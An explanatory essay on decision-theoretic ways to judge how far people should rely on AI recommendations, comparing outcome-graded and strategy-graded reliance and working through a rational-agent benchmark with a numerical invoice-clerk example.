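# Decision-theoretic benchmarks for optimal human reliance on AI recommendations

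## The choice a person faces when an AI gives advice

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems as advisers. The system examines a case and recommends an answer, which a person then accepts or overrides. Some doctors diagnose patients and some fact-checkers judge public statements this way. Researchers who study *reliance* ask how far the person should follow the advice. The person loses correct answers by overriding the AI too readily and lets its mistakes through by accepting everything.

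People who give a decision-maker AI advice usually hope for *complementary performance*, a result better than either the person or the AI achieves alone, but often they don't get it. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) cite eight studies in which people with an AI's help did worse than the AI alone. Working out what those people should have done instead requires a standard of good reliance, which their scores don't provide. Decision theory, a field shared by philosophy, economics and statistics, offers a way to build one. The benchmark is the score that an ideal reasoner could expect in the person's place, with the same information and stakes.

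### What makes up a decision problem

An accounts clerk must either pay or hold each incoming invoice. Most are in order, but some are duplicated, inflated, or forged. An AI also reads each invoice and recommends paying or holding it.

*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) gives a definition of a decision problem that fits this case and most others like it. The *state* is the fact that matters for the payoff and that the decision-maker does not know, here whether the invoice is in order. The *prior* is the probability of each state before the clerk has seen anything about the particular case; if one invoice in ten is bad, the prior probability of a bad one is 10%. The *signal* is everything the clerk sees that bears on the answer: the supplier's name, the amount, the AI's recommendation, and any confidence the AI attaches to it.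 A signal is informative only if it is more likely in one state than another, so a full description of the problem has to include how often each signal occurs in each state. The *actions* are the available choices, here pay and hold. The *payoff rule*, which many papers call a scoring rule, gives each action a score once the state is known.

Since the clerk has to act before the truth is known, the clerk should compare each action's *expected payoff*, which is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry. Carrying it has an expected payoff of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0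 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If carrying it were instead worth 4, getting wet 2 and walking dry without it 8, the walker would still rank the three results in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected payoff, 4.4 to 4. The right choice therefore depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

Payoffs can make it right to act against the more likely state. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, a traveller decides whether to book a flight that may run late. Booking scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late; declining scores −0.5 if it is on time and 0.8 if it is late. If the chance of a delay is 40%, booking has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, and declining has −0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.02. The traveller should therefore decline, even though the flight will probably leave on time. Declining is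 the better choice whenever the chance of a delay is above about 36%.

The ideal reasoner, or *rational agent*, goes through a decision problem in a fixed order. It starts from the prior, sees the signal, and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Writing θ for a state and x for the signal, the rule is

Pr(θ | x) = Pr(x | θ) × Pr(θ) / Pr(x)

The probability of a state after seeing the signal, called the *posterior*, equals the probability of the signal in that state times the prior probability of the state, divided by the overall probability of the signal. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected payoff under the posterior.

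Hullman and colleagues use the agent as a fixed benchmark for measuring how far people's behaviour departs from it. Nobody in this literature assumes that real people choose as the agent does. Expected utility theory, the formal name for the rule of maximising expected payoff, wrongly predicts many real choices, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but that leaves open whether people *should* follow the rule. The agent has only the information the clerk has, so it makes mistakes too.

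### The invoices in numbers

Some figures will make the clerk's problem definite. Working alone, the clerk makes the right decision on 75% of invoices; write pH for the probability that the person is right, so pH = 0.75. The AI attaches a flag to each recommendation. On 60% of invoices the flag reads "high confidence", and those recommendations are right 90% of the time. On the other 40% it reads "low confidence", and they are right 65% of the time. Writing pA for the probability that the AI is right, the overall figure is

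pA = 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.80

Let V be the difference in payoff between a right decision and a wrong one, and assume it is the same for both kinds of mistake. A real accounts department would probably rather hold a good invoice for a day than pay a forged one, but using a single V simplifies the arithmetic because the most accurate policy also has the highest expected payoff. Assume also that the clerk is right 75% of the time under either flag and that, given the flag, the clerk and the AI err independently.

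If the clerk must settle on one adviser for every invoice, the choice is easy. Always trusting one's own judgment yields 75% and always following the AI yields 80%. Guo and colleagues call the better of these two fixed policies the *rational baseline*. The flag allows something better. On a high flag the AI, at 90%, beats the clerk's 75%, so follow the AI. On a low flag the clerk's 75% beats the AI's 65%, so the clerk should go with their own answer. That policy yields

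0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.84

This is the *rational benchmark*, the expected payoff of an agent who chooses between the two recommendations case by case. The flag raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, which is worth 0.04V per invoice. If a right decision is worth $50 more than a wrong one, that comes to $2 per invoice.

Decision theorists call such a gap the *value of information*, the rise in a rational agent's expected payoff from seeing a signal before acting. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. An agent who has seen the evidence can still do whatever it would have done without it, so seeing it cannot lower the agent's expected payoff. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The result covers only free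 evidence, and checking an AI's answer usually takes some effort.

The agent may also gain nothing by looking at the flag. Suppose the AI were right about 81% of the time on high flags and 78% on low ones, still 80% overall. Because both figures beat the clerk's 75%, the agent would follow the AI whatever the flag read, and the flag would be worth zero even though it carried information about the AI's accuracy. The clerk's actual flag is worth four points because the AI's accuracy under a low flag drops below the clerk's own.

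A clerk who knew only that the AI is right 80% of the time and that she is right 75% of the time could do no better than to always follow the AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) cites a "no free lunch" theorem that a rule for combining a person and an AI using only their overall accuracies cannot, in general, beat the better of the two. Complementary performance, in which the pair does better than either alone, therefore requires information that distinguishes one case from another.

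### What a disagreement reveals

The clerk's choice of adviser matters only when the two recommendations differ. If there are only two possible actions, exactly one adviser is right in that case, and Bayes' rule gives the odds that each adviser is the right one.

Suppose the AI recommends holding an invoice that the clerk would have paid, with a high flag. Before comparing answers, the AI had a 90% chance of being right. The disagreement is new evidence, and it counts against the AI. If the AI is right, the two disagree only when the clerk is wrong, which happens 25% of the time. If the AI is wrong, they disagree whenever the clerk is right, which happens 75% of the time. So the probability that the AI is right, given a high flag and a disagreement, is

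(0.90 × 0.25) / (0.90 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75) = 0.225 / 0.300 = 75%

With a low flag the same steps give

(0.65 × 0.25) / (0.65 × 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.75) = 0.1625 / 0.425 ≈ 38%

Both numbers are well below the AI's headline accuracy under the same flag, and they should be. An adviser who is right nine times in ten is right less often than that on the occasions when a fairly competent colleague disagrees. Counting invoices may make this easier to see. Out of 1,000:

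| Flag | Both right | Both wrong | Only the AI right | Only the clerk right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence (600 invoices) | 405 | 15 | 135 | 45 |
| Low confidence (400 invoices) | 195 | 35 | 65 | 105 |

The clerk and the AI disagree on 350 of the 1,000 invoices. A clerk who always sides with the AI gets 200 of those right. A clerk who sides with it only on high flags gets 135 + 105 = 240. The extra 40 are the same four-point gain as before, and they all come from the 170 disagreements under a low flag.

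The invoice example assumes for convenience that the clerk and the AI make independent errors. The 75% and 38% figures depend heavily on this assumption, but the 84% figure requires only each adviser's accuracy under each flag. If the clerk and the AI both go by the letterhead, a good forgery fools them together. Suppose their errors overlap as much as their accuracies allow. On high flags, the clerk is then wrong every time the AI is, so the AI is right in all their disagreements. On low flags, the AI is wrong every time the clerk is, so it is right in none of them. Real cases presumably lie somewhere between independence and this extreme, since what a person knows and what an AI has learned often draw on the same evidence. The amount of overlap is central to the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026).

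### Good decisions that turn out badly

Even the best policy here gets 160 invoices in 1,000 wrong. On 50 of them, the clerk and the AI make the same mistake. On another 45, the clerk accepts the AI's answer because its confidence is high, but the answer is wrong. On the remaining 65, the clerk overrides the AI because its confidence is low, but its answer is right. Given what the clerk knew, all 110 decisions to accept or override the AI were correct, because each choice had the better odds. A manager reviewing these errors afterwards could easily mistake the 45 for blind trust and the 65 for stubbornness.

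Decision analysts regard it as obvious that a good decision cannot guarantee a good outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, quote one of them, Edwards, who called this "a very familiar elementary point". They then showed that it is less familiar to other people. Twenty undergraduates read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, though the facts before the operation were identical and the instructions told them to judge the thinking behind the decision.

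The original study had only twenty students, and each of them saw both endings. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study with 692 people, showed each of them only one ending, and found a larger effect. The effect appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Outcomes still have two legitimate uses, according to Baron and Hershey. If the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision-maker had reason to expect it. People can also use results to learn the odds for future decisions, much as they can draw cards from an unfamiliar deck to learn how many are red. If nobody has told the clerk that high flags are right 90% of the time, the clerk can learn this from a record of past invoices. Knowing this helps the clerk with the next invoice but does not change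 the quality of the last decision.

Researchers have proposed four standards for judging the clerk's reliance. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with lawyers' use of AI, judges reliance by its outcome, so reliance is appropriate when the user adopts correct output and rejects incorrect output. Guo and colleagues compare reliance with the best use of the information available at the time. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model the best choice for someone who also counts the cost of effort, c. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, look for the best division of work between people and AI, given how people actually behave.

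## Judging reliance by the outcome or by what could be expected

Most experiments on AI advice judge reliance by its outcome, comparing each decision with the correct answer. Accepting a wrong recommendation counts as *over-reliance*, rejecting a right one as *under-reliance*, and any other decision as appropriate. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this *outcome-graded reliance*, because a decision can be graded only once the correct answer is known.

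Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance and found ten using roughly this plain form. Ten more used a refinement from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. The plain form credits people with relying on the AI even when they merely reached the same right answer themselves. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each participant answer, see the advice, then answer again. They count only the cases where exactly one of the first answer and the advice was right. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

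The accounts clerk who sides with the AI on high flags and overrides it on low ones would get these marks over 1,000 invoices:

| Clerk's first answer | AI's advice | Final decision | Mark | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the AI | Correct AI reliance | 135 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Under-reliance | 65 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance | 105 |
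| Right | Wrong | Follows the AI | Over-reliance | 45 |

Relative AI reliance is 135/200, or 67.5%, and relative self-reliance is 105/150, or 70%. A perfect score would be 100% on both, but no policy available to this clerk gets more invoices right than the one that produced these scores.

### The case for grading by outcome

Grading reliance by outcome requires the true answers and a record of what the AI recommended and what the person did, but no theory of what the person believed or ought to have believed. For decisions with two options, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that three proportions are enough: the AI's accuracy pA, the share a of its recommendations that people accept, and the accuracy F of the final decisions. Right recommendations that people accepted then make up (F + a + pA − 1)/2 of all cases, and the shares of the other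 three combinations of right or wrong and accepted or rejected follow by subtraction.

Judging reliance by the outcome also counts the mistakes that hurt people. Schemmer and colleagues see a large ethical difference between a physician who would have found a cancer unaided but misses it because the AI's advice was wrong, and one who would have missed it anyway. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented. Many organisations keep a person in the process to catch such errors, and the share of wrong recommendations that the person fails to catch directly measures how well that works.

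A grader who knows the correct answers still needs a payoff rule to judge reliance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested advice from a large language model on two kinds of task. In numerical estimation, a person who switched to a wrong figure that was closer to the truth than their own could count as relying well. On multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, every wrong option was equally wrong, so accepting wrong advice always counted as over-reliance.

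### Grading the strategy

Fok and Weld's alternative is *strategy-graded reliance*, in which a person relies appropriately by accepting the recommendation when the AI is expected to do better than the person, and rejecting it otherwise. Automation research already contained a similar idea. According to Schemmer and colleagues, Wang and colleagues argued in 2008 that an operator who is 50% reliable should always rely on a machine that is 99% reliable.

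Fok and Weld complain that outcome grading works only in hindsight. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the patient then had an unlucky result. But hindsight alone can't disqualify a measure, because researchers nearly always work in hindsight, and accuracy too can only be measured afterwards. Fok and Weld accept that the same is true of complementary performance, which they nonetheless call the "holy grail". Relying on hindsight does make outcome grading useless as advice, because the clerk can't act on "accept it if it's right".

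Judging reliance by the outcome can also hide what went wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, illustrates over-reliance with a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Most readers would blame the doctor for not checking. But an outcome-based measure would also count it as over-reliance if the doctor had compared the diagnosis with every symptom and still found it convincing.

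They also object that judging reliance by the outcome makes the verdict depend on chance. Suppose two people submit identical loan applications, and the AI predicts that each is unlikely to default. One repays and the other defaults. Judged by the outcome, a loan officer who accepted both predictions relied appropriately once and inappropriately once, although nothing available at the time distinguished the two applicants.

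### Whether averaging removes the luck

Outcomes are a reasonable way to compare loan officers over thousands of cases, because good and bad luck cancel out. If two officers handle the same large set of applications, their outcome-graded totals will usually rank them correctly. Baron and Hershey also support this use when they point out that results are fair evidence if the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew.

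But averaging does not make the mistakes avoidable. Suppose 100 applicants look exactly alike, the AI recommends lending to all of them, and 80 will repay. An officer who accepts every recommendation makes 80 right decisions and 20 that count as over-reliance. The proportions would be the same with 100,000 such applicants. If the bank tells the officer to cut over-reliance and the officer rejects ten recommendations at random, on average two of those ten will have been wrong and eight right. Over-reliance then falls from 20 cases to 18, but right decisions also fall, from 80 to 74.

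Schoeffer and colleagues prove the general result. If a person cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones and there are two options, expected accuracy is

a × pA + (1 − a) × (1 − pA) = (1 − pA) + (2pA − 1) × a

When people can't tell which recommendations are correct, and the AI is right more than half the time, their expected accuracy rises with every recommendation they accept, so they should accept them all. Yet Schoeffer and colleagues suggest calling people over-reliant when the share of recommendations they accept, a, exceeds the AI's accuracy, pA, because a perfect record is possible only when the two are equal. With an AI that is 70% accurate, someone who blindly accepts 70% of its recommendations can expect to be right 58% of the time. Accepting all of them would raise that to 70% but would count as over-reliance.

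The defence is initially more convincing for Fok and Weld's most lopsided example, in which a person who has been right 60% of the time works with an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time. Unsure of the answer, the person accepts the AI's recommendation, which turns out to be one of the rare wrong ones. Outcome grading makes the decision inappropriate, which seems absurd. But over 100,000 cases, a person who always accepts would rely appropriately 99,999 times, which agrees with common sense. The problem returns when researchers report the wrong recommendations separately, as many do. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 of the 22 papers included a measure of over-reliance. In this example, the person accepted the AI's only wrong recommendation, so the over-reliance rate is 100%.

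Pooling all the cases into one score avoids that result, but the score can then rise simply because people accept more advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of AI advice and 3.8 with another. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

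Schemmer and colleagues concede much of this. They write that if all the AI's errors are random, people should always follow the AI when it is better on average and never when it is worse. They restrict their measures to tasks where a good share of the errors follow a pattern that people might spot, and they call a perfect score a "theoretical goal". Their actual test of appropriate reliance is complementary performance. Their position is therefore closer to Fok and Weld's than the two labels suggest, but other researchers often use the measures without the test. For example, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses both measures and describes the ideal as relying on the AI when it is correct and refraining when it is not.

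Averaging is hardest to apply where people now use language models most freely, such as for career or relationship advice. These questions have no answer key, so Ibrahim and colleagues propose asking whether the user reached the desired outcome. A user who relied on the model and did not reach it would have over-relied. By this measure, a person who takes sensible advice to join a firm that then goes bankrupt would have over-relied, and most people don't choose enough careers for their luck to even out. Researchers could average over many users instead, but they would have to wait for the consequences, which Ibrahim and colleagues think could take days or weeks.

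### Equal reliance and unequal results

Fok and Weld also argue that perfect outcome-graded reliance says little about how good the decisions are. Avery and Blake each sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but it gives explanations that let both of them see at once whether its answer is correct. Each accepts the right answers and works out the rest unaided:

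Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, but their results differ by 27 percentage points. On 45% of the images, Blake rejects a wrong recommendation and gives a different wrong answer, and each of these cases counts as appropriate reliance.

This objection is their weakest argument for replacing outcome grading with strategy grading. Avery and Blake know exactly when the AI is right, so they also follow the best strategy available, and strategy grading would give them equal marks too. A defender can say the marks should be equal, because a measure of reliance shouldn't reflect that Blake is worse than Avery at recognising images. Still, the example shows that neither kind of reliance score can substitute for a measure of the quality of the final decisions. Fok and Weld draw the same conclusion. They advise researchers to adopt the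 strategy-graded definition or drop the term "appropriate reliance", and they consider overall performance the better objective.

### Too much reliance and too little at once

Guo and colleagues found a contradiction in how researchers interpret their results. When people with AI advice do better than they would alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on the AI too little. But several studies with that result also graded the individual decisions and found that most of the loss came from over-reliance, where people accepted wrong recommendations.

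A second clerk, who ignores the flags, shows how both diagnoses arise. This clerk disagrees with the AI on the same 350 invoices and follows its advice on 60% of them, chosen at random. The clerk therefore follows the AI in 120 of the 200 disagreements where it is right and in 90 of the 150 where it is wrong. This gives 780 correct invoices, compared with 750 for the clerk alone and 800 for the AI. Of the 220 mistakes, 140 come from accepting wrong advice (including 50 where the clerk had made the same mistake) and 80 from rejecting right advice.

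A manager who looked only at the 140 and the 80 would tell the clerk to trust the AI less. If the clerk kept choosing at random, that would lower accuracy, to as little as 750 if the clerk never deferred to the AI. Telling the clerk to accept everything would raise accuracy to 800, and reading the flags would raise it to 840.

A defender of outcome grading can fairly say that the manager has misused a correct tally, which records the mistakes that occurred but doesn't imply that people should change how much they rely on the AI overall. But researchers do use the tally to choose remedies, and Guo and colleagues object that it doesn't separate two faults that need different remedies. A person may misjudge how accurate the AI is in general, in which case stating its accuracy may help. Or the person may know its accuracy and still choose badly in a particular case, perhaps because they lack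 motivation or the display is unclear.

They also object that the marks do not reflect how close the decision was. Accepting a wrong recommendation loses little on average when the AI and the person were about equally likely to be right, but loses a lot when the person was far more likely to be right. Both mistakes get the same mark, and averaging cannot separate them because they differ in the odds before the decision, which outcome grading leaves out.

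### Expected on what information?

Strategy grading puts the odds back in, and gives up the cheapness of outcome grading to do so. Someone has to say how well the AI and the person could each have been *expected* to do. Fok and Weld list four things on which that expectation might rest, without choosing among them:

- **Past performance.** If the AI has the better record, the person defers to it every time, which rules out complementary performance.
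- **The features of the case.** A camera's automatic exposure usually works but goes wrong in snow, so experienced photographers override it there.
- **The AI's recommendation.** A person who knows that the AI seldom raises a false alarm can accept its positive answers and examine only the negative ones.
- **The AI's explanation.** Fok and Weld expect this to add something only when it lets the person verify the answer.

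The same decision can be judged right or wrong depending on what the expectation is based on. The first clerk should side with the AI in all 350 disagreements if the expectation is based on past performance, but in only 180 if it takes the flags into account. The judgment also depends on whose expectation is used. Fok and Weld note that a team may do worse if the person misjudges how accurate they are relative to the AI. If the person's own beliefs set the standard, a clerk who wrongly thinks the AI is useless would count as relying on it appropriately by ignoring it.

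In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, how much people should have relied on the system depends on what they are assumed to know about its accuracy. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a system that was 86% accurate in general. The researchers chose the 16 reviews in the main task so that the system was right on eight, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was. When the advice came without explanations, people whose first answer was wrong switched to the system's right answer only 30% of the time, which the researchers read as severe under-reliance. Participants alone were right about 55% of the time, so someone who knew the 86% figure should have switched far more often, but someone who knew that the system was right on only half of these 16 reviews, and had no way to tell which half, should never have switched.

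## The best decision possible with what the person was shown

Guo and colleagues' benchmark is the performance of a rational agent that sees exactly what the person saw and also knows how often each combination of case, advice and right answer occurs in the experiment. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review study, the agent would therefore use the AI's 50% accuracy on the 16 reviews rather than its 86% accuracy in general. The participants could not have known the 50% figure, so it would be unfair to blame them for doing worse than the agent. The comparison measures how much the advice was worth to someone who used it perfectly, and how much of that value the participants got.

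### A yardstick from research on charts

The method comes from studies of charts. People may decide well with a new chart because they read it well or because the decisions were easy without it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, distinguish these explanations by calculating how well a rational agent would do on the same task with and without the chart.

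In their example, someone decides each evening whether to salt a car park. The person loses 100 points if they leave it unsalted and it freezes, 10 points if they salt it and it doesn't freeze, and nothing otherwise. The forecast low is always 5°C, but some forecasts are less certain than others, so the chance of freezing is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%. These four chances occur equally often and average about 8%.

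Salting is the better choice once the chance of freezing passes 1 in 11, or about 9%. An agent who cannot see how uncertain the forecast is knows only that the average chance is 8%, so it never salts and expects to score −7.96 points an evening, which is the rational baseline. An agent who sees a chart of the uncertainty salts on the two riskier kinds of evening and expects to score −5.69, which is the rational benchmark. The chart can therefore improve the expected score by at most 2.27 points an evening. A chart that showed only the expected temperature would not improve it at all, because that temperature is the same every evening.

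Researchers can calculate the best possible score and the baseline score without the display before anyone takes part, and the baseline can change how they interpret a result. In 2018, Fernandes and colleagues tested displays of bus arrival times. With one display, about 80% of people's decisions earned more than 90% of the best possible score. Wu and colleagues calculated that an agent who never looked at the display and left for the stop at the same well-chosen time on every trial would earn 90% to 96% of the best possible score, depending on the payoffs. The participants' high scores were therefore weak evidence that the display had helped them.

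### Two recommenders and a decision-maker

Guo and colleagues apply this method to AI advice by separating three roles. The *human recommender* answers without seeing the AI's answer, the *AI recommender* gives its own answer, and the *decision-maker* looks at both and chooses which to follow. In many experiments, one person fills both human roles by answering alone, seeing the advice and then answering again.

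Guo and colleagues assume that people form their own view before consulting the AI's advice. If people see the advice first, the researcher has no record of what they would have answered alone. If they never consult it, the researcher can't tell from their final answers how they weigh advice.

The *reliance level*, γ, covers only the cases where the two recommendations differ, since following either one gives the same answer in the rest:

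γ = Pr(the final decision follows the AI | the recommendations differ)

Write yH and yA for the person's and the AI's recommendations, y for the right answer, x for the signal, and S for the payoff rule. The rational baseline, R₀, is the better of the two average payoffs:

R₀ = max{ E[S(yH, y)], E[S(yA, y)] }

For the rational benchmark, R, the agent picks the better recommendation for each signal, and the average comes afterwards:

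R = E[ max{ E[S(yH, y) | x], E[S(yA, y) | x] } ]

Guo and colleagues call the difference, Δ = R − R₀, the *value of rational complementation*. It is the value of information for this choice, so it cannot be negative. Amin and colleagues point out that someone with a worse decision rule cannot gain more from a signal than an ideal user would.

For the invoices, counting a right decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0, R₀ is 0.80, R is 0.84 and Δ is 0.04. The rational agent follows the AI in all 180 disagreements under a high flag and in none of the 170 under a low flag. It therefore follows the AI in 180 of the 350 disagreements, or about 51%. Guo and colleagues call this rate the *appropriate reliance level*. A person over-relies if their own rate is higher and under-relies if it is lower. Over-reliance is therefore a property of a person's whole record, and accepting one wrong recommendation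 is no longer enough to show it.

### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

A clerk can have exactly the right reliance level and still do badly. Suppose a clerk ignores the flags and sides with the AI in a random 51% of disagreements. This clerk would be right, on average, in the 600 cases where both advisers have the right answer, in about 103 of the 200 disagreements where the AI is right, and in about 73 of the 150 where the AI is wrong. The total is 776 out of 1,000, or 77.6%, which is worse than the 80% from always accepting the AI's recommendation.

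Guo and colleagues define another ideal, the *mis-reliant rational benchmark* (Rm), to separate how often people follow the AI from which cases they follow it in. Rm is the best expected payoff available to an agent who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. The agent ranks the cases where the person and the AI disagree by how much better the AI's recommendation is expected to do than the person's own decision, then follows the AI in the highest-ranked cases until it reaches the person's total.

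In the invoice example, the agent first follows the AI in the 180 high-flag disagreements. The AI is right in 135 of these and the clerk in 45, so each time the agent follows the AI adds half a right decision on average. In the 170 low-flag disagreements, the AI is right in 65 and the clerk in 105, so each time the agent follows the AI reduces the total by about a quarter of a right decision on average. Rm therefore rises from 750 right decisions when the agent never follows the AI to 840 at a reliance level of 51%, then falls to 800 when the agent always follows the AI.

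Writing B for the payoff that the person actually achieves on average, the two losses are

reliance loss = (R − Rm) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / Δ

They add up to (R − B)/Δ, the person's total shortfall from the benchmark. If the total is below 1, the person beat both fixed policies and so achieved complementary performance.

The six clerks below differ only in how they settle disagreements. Losses are in invoices per 1,000, and dividing them by 40 gives the ratios in the formulas.

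| When the clerk follows the AI | Reliance level | Right decisions | Best possible at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On high flags only | 51% | 840 | 840 | 0 | 0 |
| In 51% of disagreements, at random | 51% | 776 | 840 | 0 | 64 |
| In 60% of disagreements, at random | 60% | 780 | 833 | 7 | 53 |
| Always | 100% | 800 | 800 | 40 | 0 |
| Never | 0% | 750 | 750 | 90 | 0 |
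| On low flags only | 49% | 710 | 835 | 5 | 125 |

The clerk who always follows the AI has only reliance loss, and so does the clerk who never follows it. Neither chooses which disagreements to follow the AI in, so neither can choose the wrong ones.

The clerk who follows the AI in a random 60% of disagreements seemed to rely on it both too little and too much. According to the split, the clerk does over-rely on it, but this accounts for only 7 of the 60 lost invoices. The other 53 are lost because the clerk follows the AI in the wrong cases, and the remedy is to get the clerk to read the flags.

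### One loss can grow as the other shrinks

Lowering the clerk's reliance level from 60% to the "appropriate" 51% would eliminate the reliance loss, the smaller of the two losses, but would reduce accuracy if the clerk still chose at random. The clerk would get 776 invoices right instead of 780, because the discrimination loss would grow from 53 invoices to 64. The best reliance level for someone who can't tell the cases apart is 100%, and 51% is appropriate only for a person who picks the cases as well as the rational agent does. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that whatever reduces one loss will probably affect the other, but calling 51% "appropriate" could lead researchers to treat it as a target for everyone.

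*Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids this problem with a similar split from signal detection theory, which models how people tell a real signal from noise. It distinguishes between a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong and their *response bias*, which is how readily they take advice in general. It then calculates accuracy for each combination of the two, given how accurate the person and the AI are alone. A researcher can use this to find the response bias that suits a given ability. When the person and the AI are equally accurate, a neutral bias is best.

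People can also improve by following the AI more often, without getting any better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, this was enough to raise appropriate reliance, graded by outcome, from 61.8% with the plainest of four presentations of the advice to 66.9% with the fullest. Following the advice more often helped because overriding it was more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

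Discrimination loss also covers more than one kind of failure. Guo and colleagues mention misjudging the AI's chance of being right and misjudging one's own, but the clerk who follows the AI only on low flags fails in a third way. This clerk notices the flags but reads them backwards, and a single sentence of instruction would recover all 130 lost invoices. The random clerks would first have to start looking at the flags. An earlier split by Wu and colleagues separates the two kinds of clerk. Their *belief loss* is the payoff people lose because their choices don't vary with the information that matters, and their *optimization loss* is what they lose because their choices vary with it in the wrong way. The clerk who reads the flags backwards therefore has no belief loss.

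### Counting losses in payoff

Guo and colleagues reject a simpler measure, the distance in percentage points between the person's reliance level and the appropriate one, because equal distances can lead to very different losses. A clerk who reads the flags but follows the AI in 30 too few disagreements loses 15 right decisions. Following it in 30 too many loses only 7, because the AI's disadvantage under a low flag is smaller than its advantage under a high one. Guo and colleagues also give an extreme case in which neither the person nor the AI has any information about the answer. Every reliance level from 0% to 100% then earns the same poor payoff, so even a large distance from the "best" level doesn't reduce it.

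Payoffs can also reflect how much each mistake matters. If the accounts department loses $50,000 on one forged invoice and $50 on another, an acceptance rate counts the two mistakes equally, while a payoff rule can weight them by the money lost.

Dividing by Δ puts experiments with different payoffs on one scale, where the baseline is 0 and the benchmark is 1. The scale is harder to interpret when Δ is small. The clerk who follows the AI in a random 51% of disagreements has a discrimination loss of 1.6, meaning that choosing cases poorly loses 1.6 times as much payoff as reading the flags could add to the better fixed policy. Δ would be zero, and the ratios undefined, with the flag from the opening example that left the AI ahead of the clerk on every invoice. The losses in plain payoff would still make sense, so it is safer to report them too.

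### Estimating the benchmark from an experiment

When the signal takes only a few values, the benchmark is easy to calculate. The researcher sorts the invoices by flag, counts how often the clerk and the AI were right for each flag, and credits the agent with the higher count.

The best possible decision is harder to work out in most experiments. Guo and colleagues imagine one in which 200 people each judge whether 20 defendants will be re-arrested, first alone and then with an AI's advice. That yields 4,000 observations, but the signal includes the defendant's whole profile, and few profiles are alike. If a profile appears only once, nobody can count how often the AI is right about people with that profile. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate one estimate that is too high and another that is too low.

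The upper bound is calculated as if the frequencies in the data were the true odds. When a case is unique, its observed frequency can only be 0% or 100%, so the agent in effect knows the answer. Suppose the clerk's signal included the supplier's name and the exact amount, so that every invoice was unique. The agent would then follow the correct adviser in all 350 disagreements and go wrong only on the 50 invoices where both advisers were wrong. The estimated benchmark would be 950 right decisions, although the real one is 840.

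This is hindsight, so it has the same main fault as outcome grading. The clerk who reads the flags perfectly would appear to lose 110 invoices, even though no available policy could have made fewer mistakes overall. The split would be misleading too. At this clerk's reliance level, an agent with hindsight would follow the AI in 180 of the 200 disagreements where it was right and reach 930, so the clerk would seem to have a reliance loss of 20 invoices and a discrimination loss of 90. Such an upper bound can make people look bad at choosing cases when they have chosen as well as anyone could.

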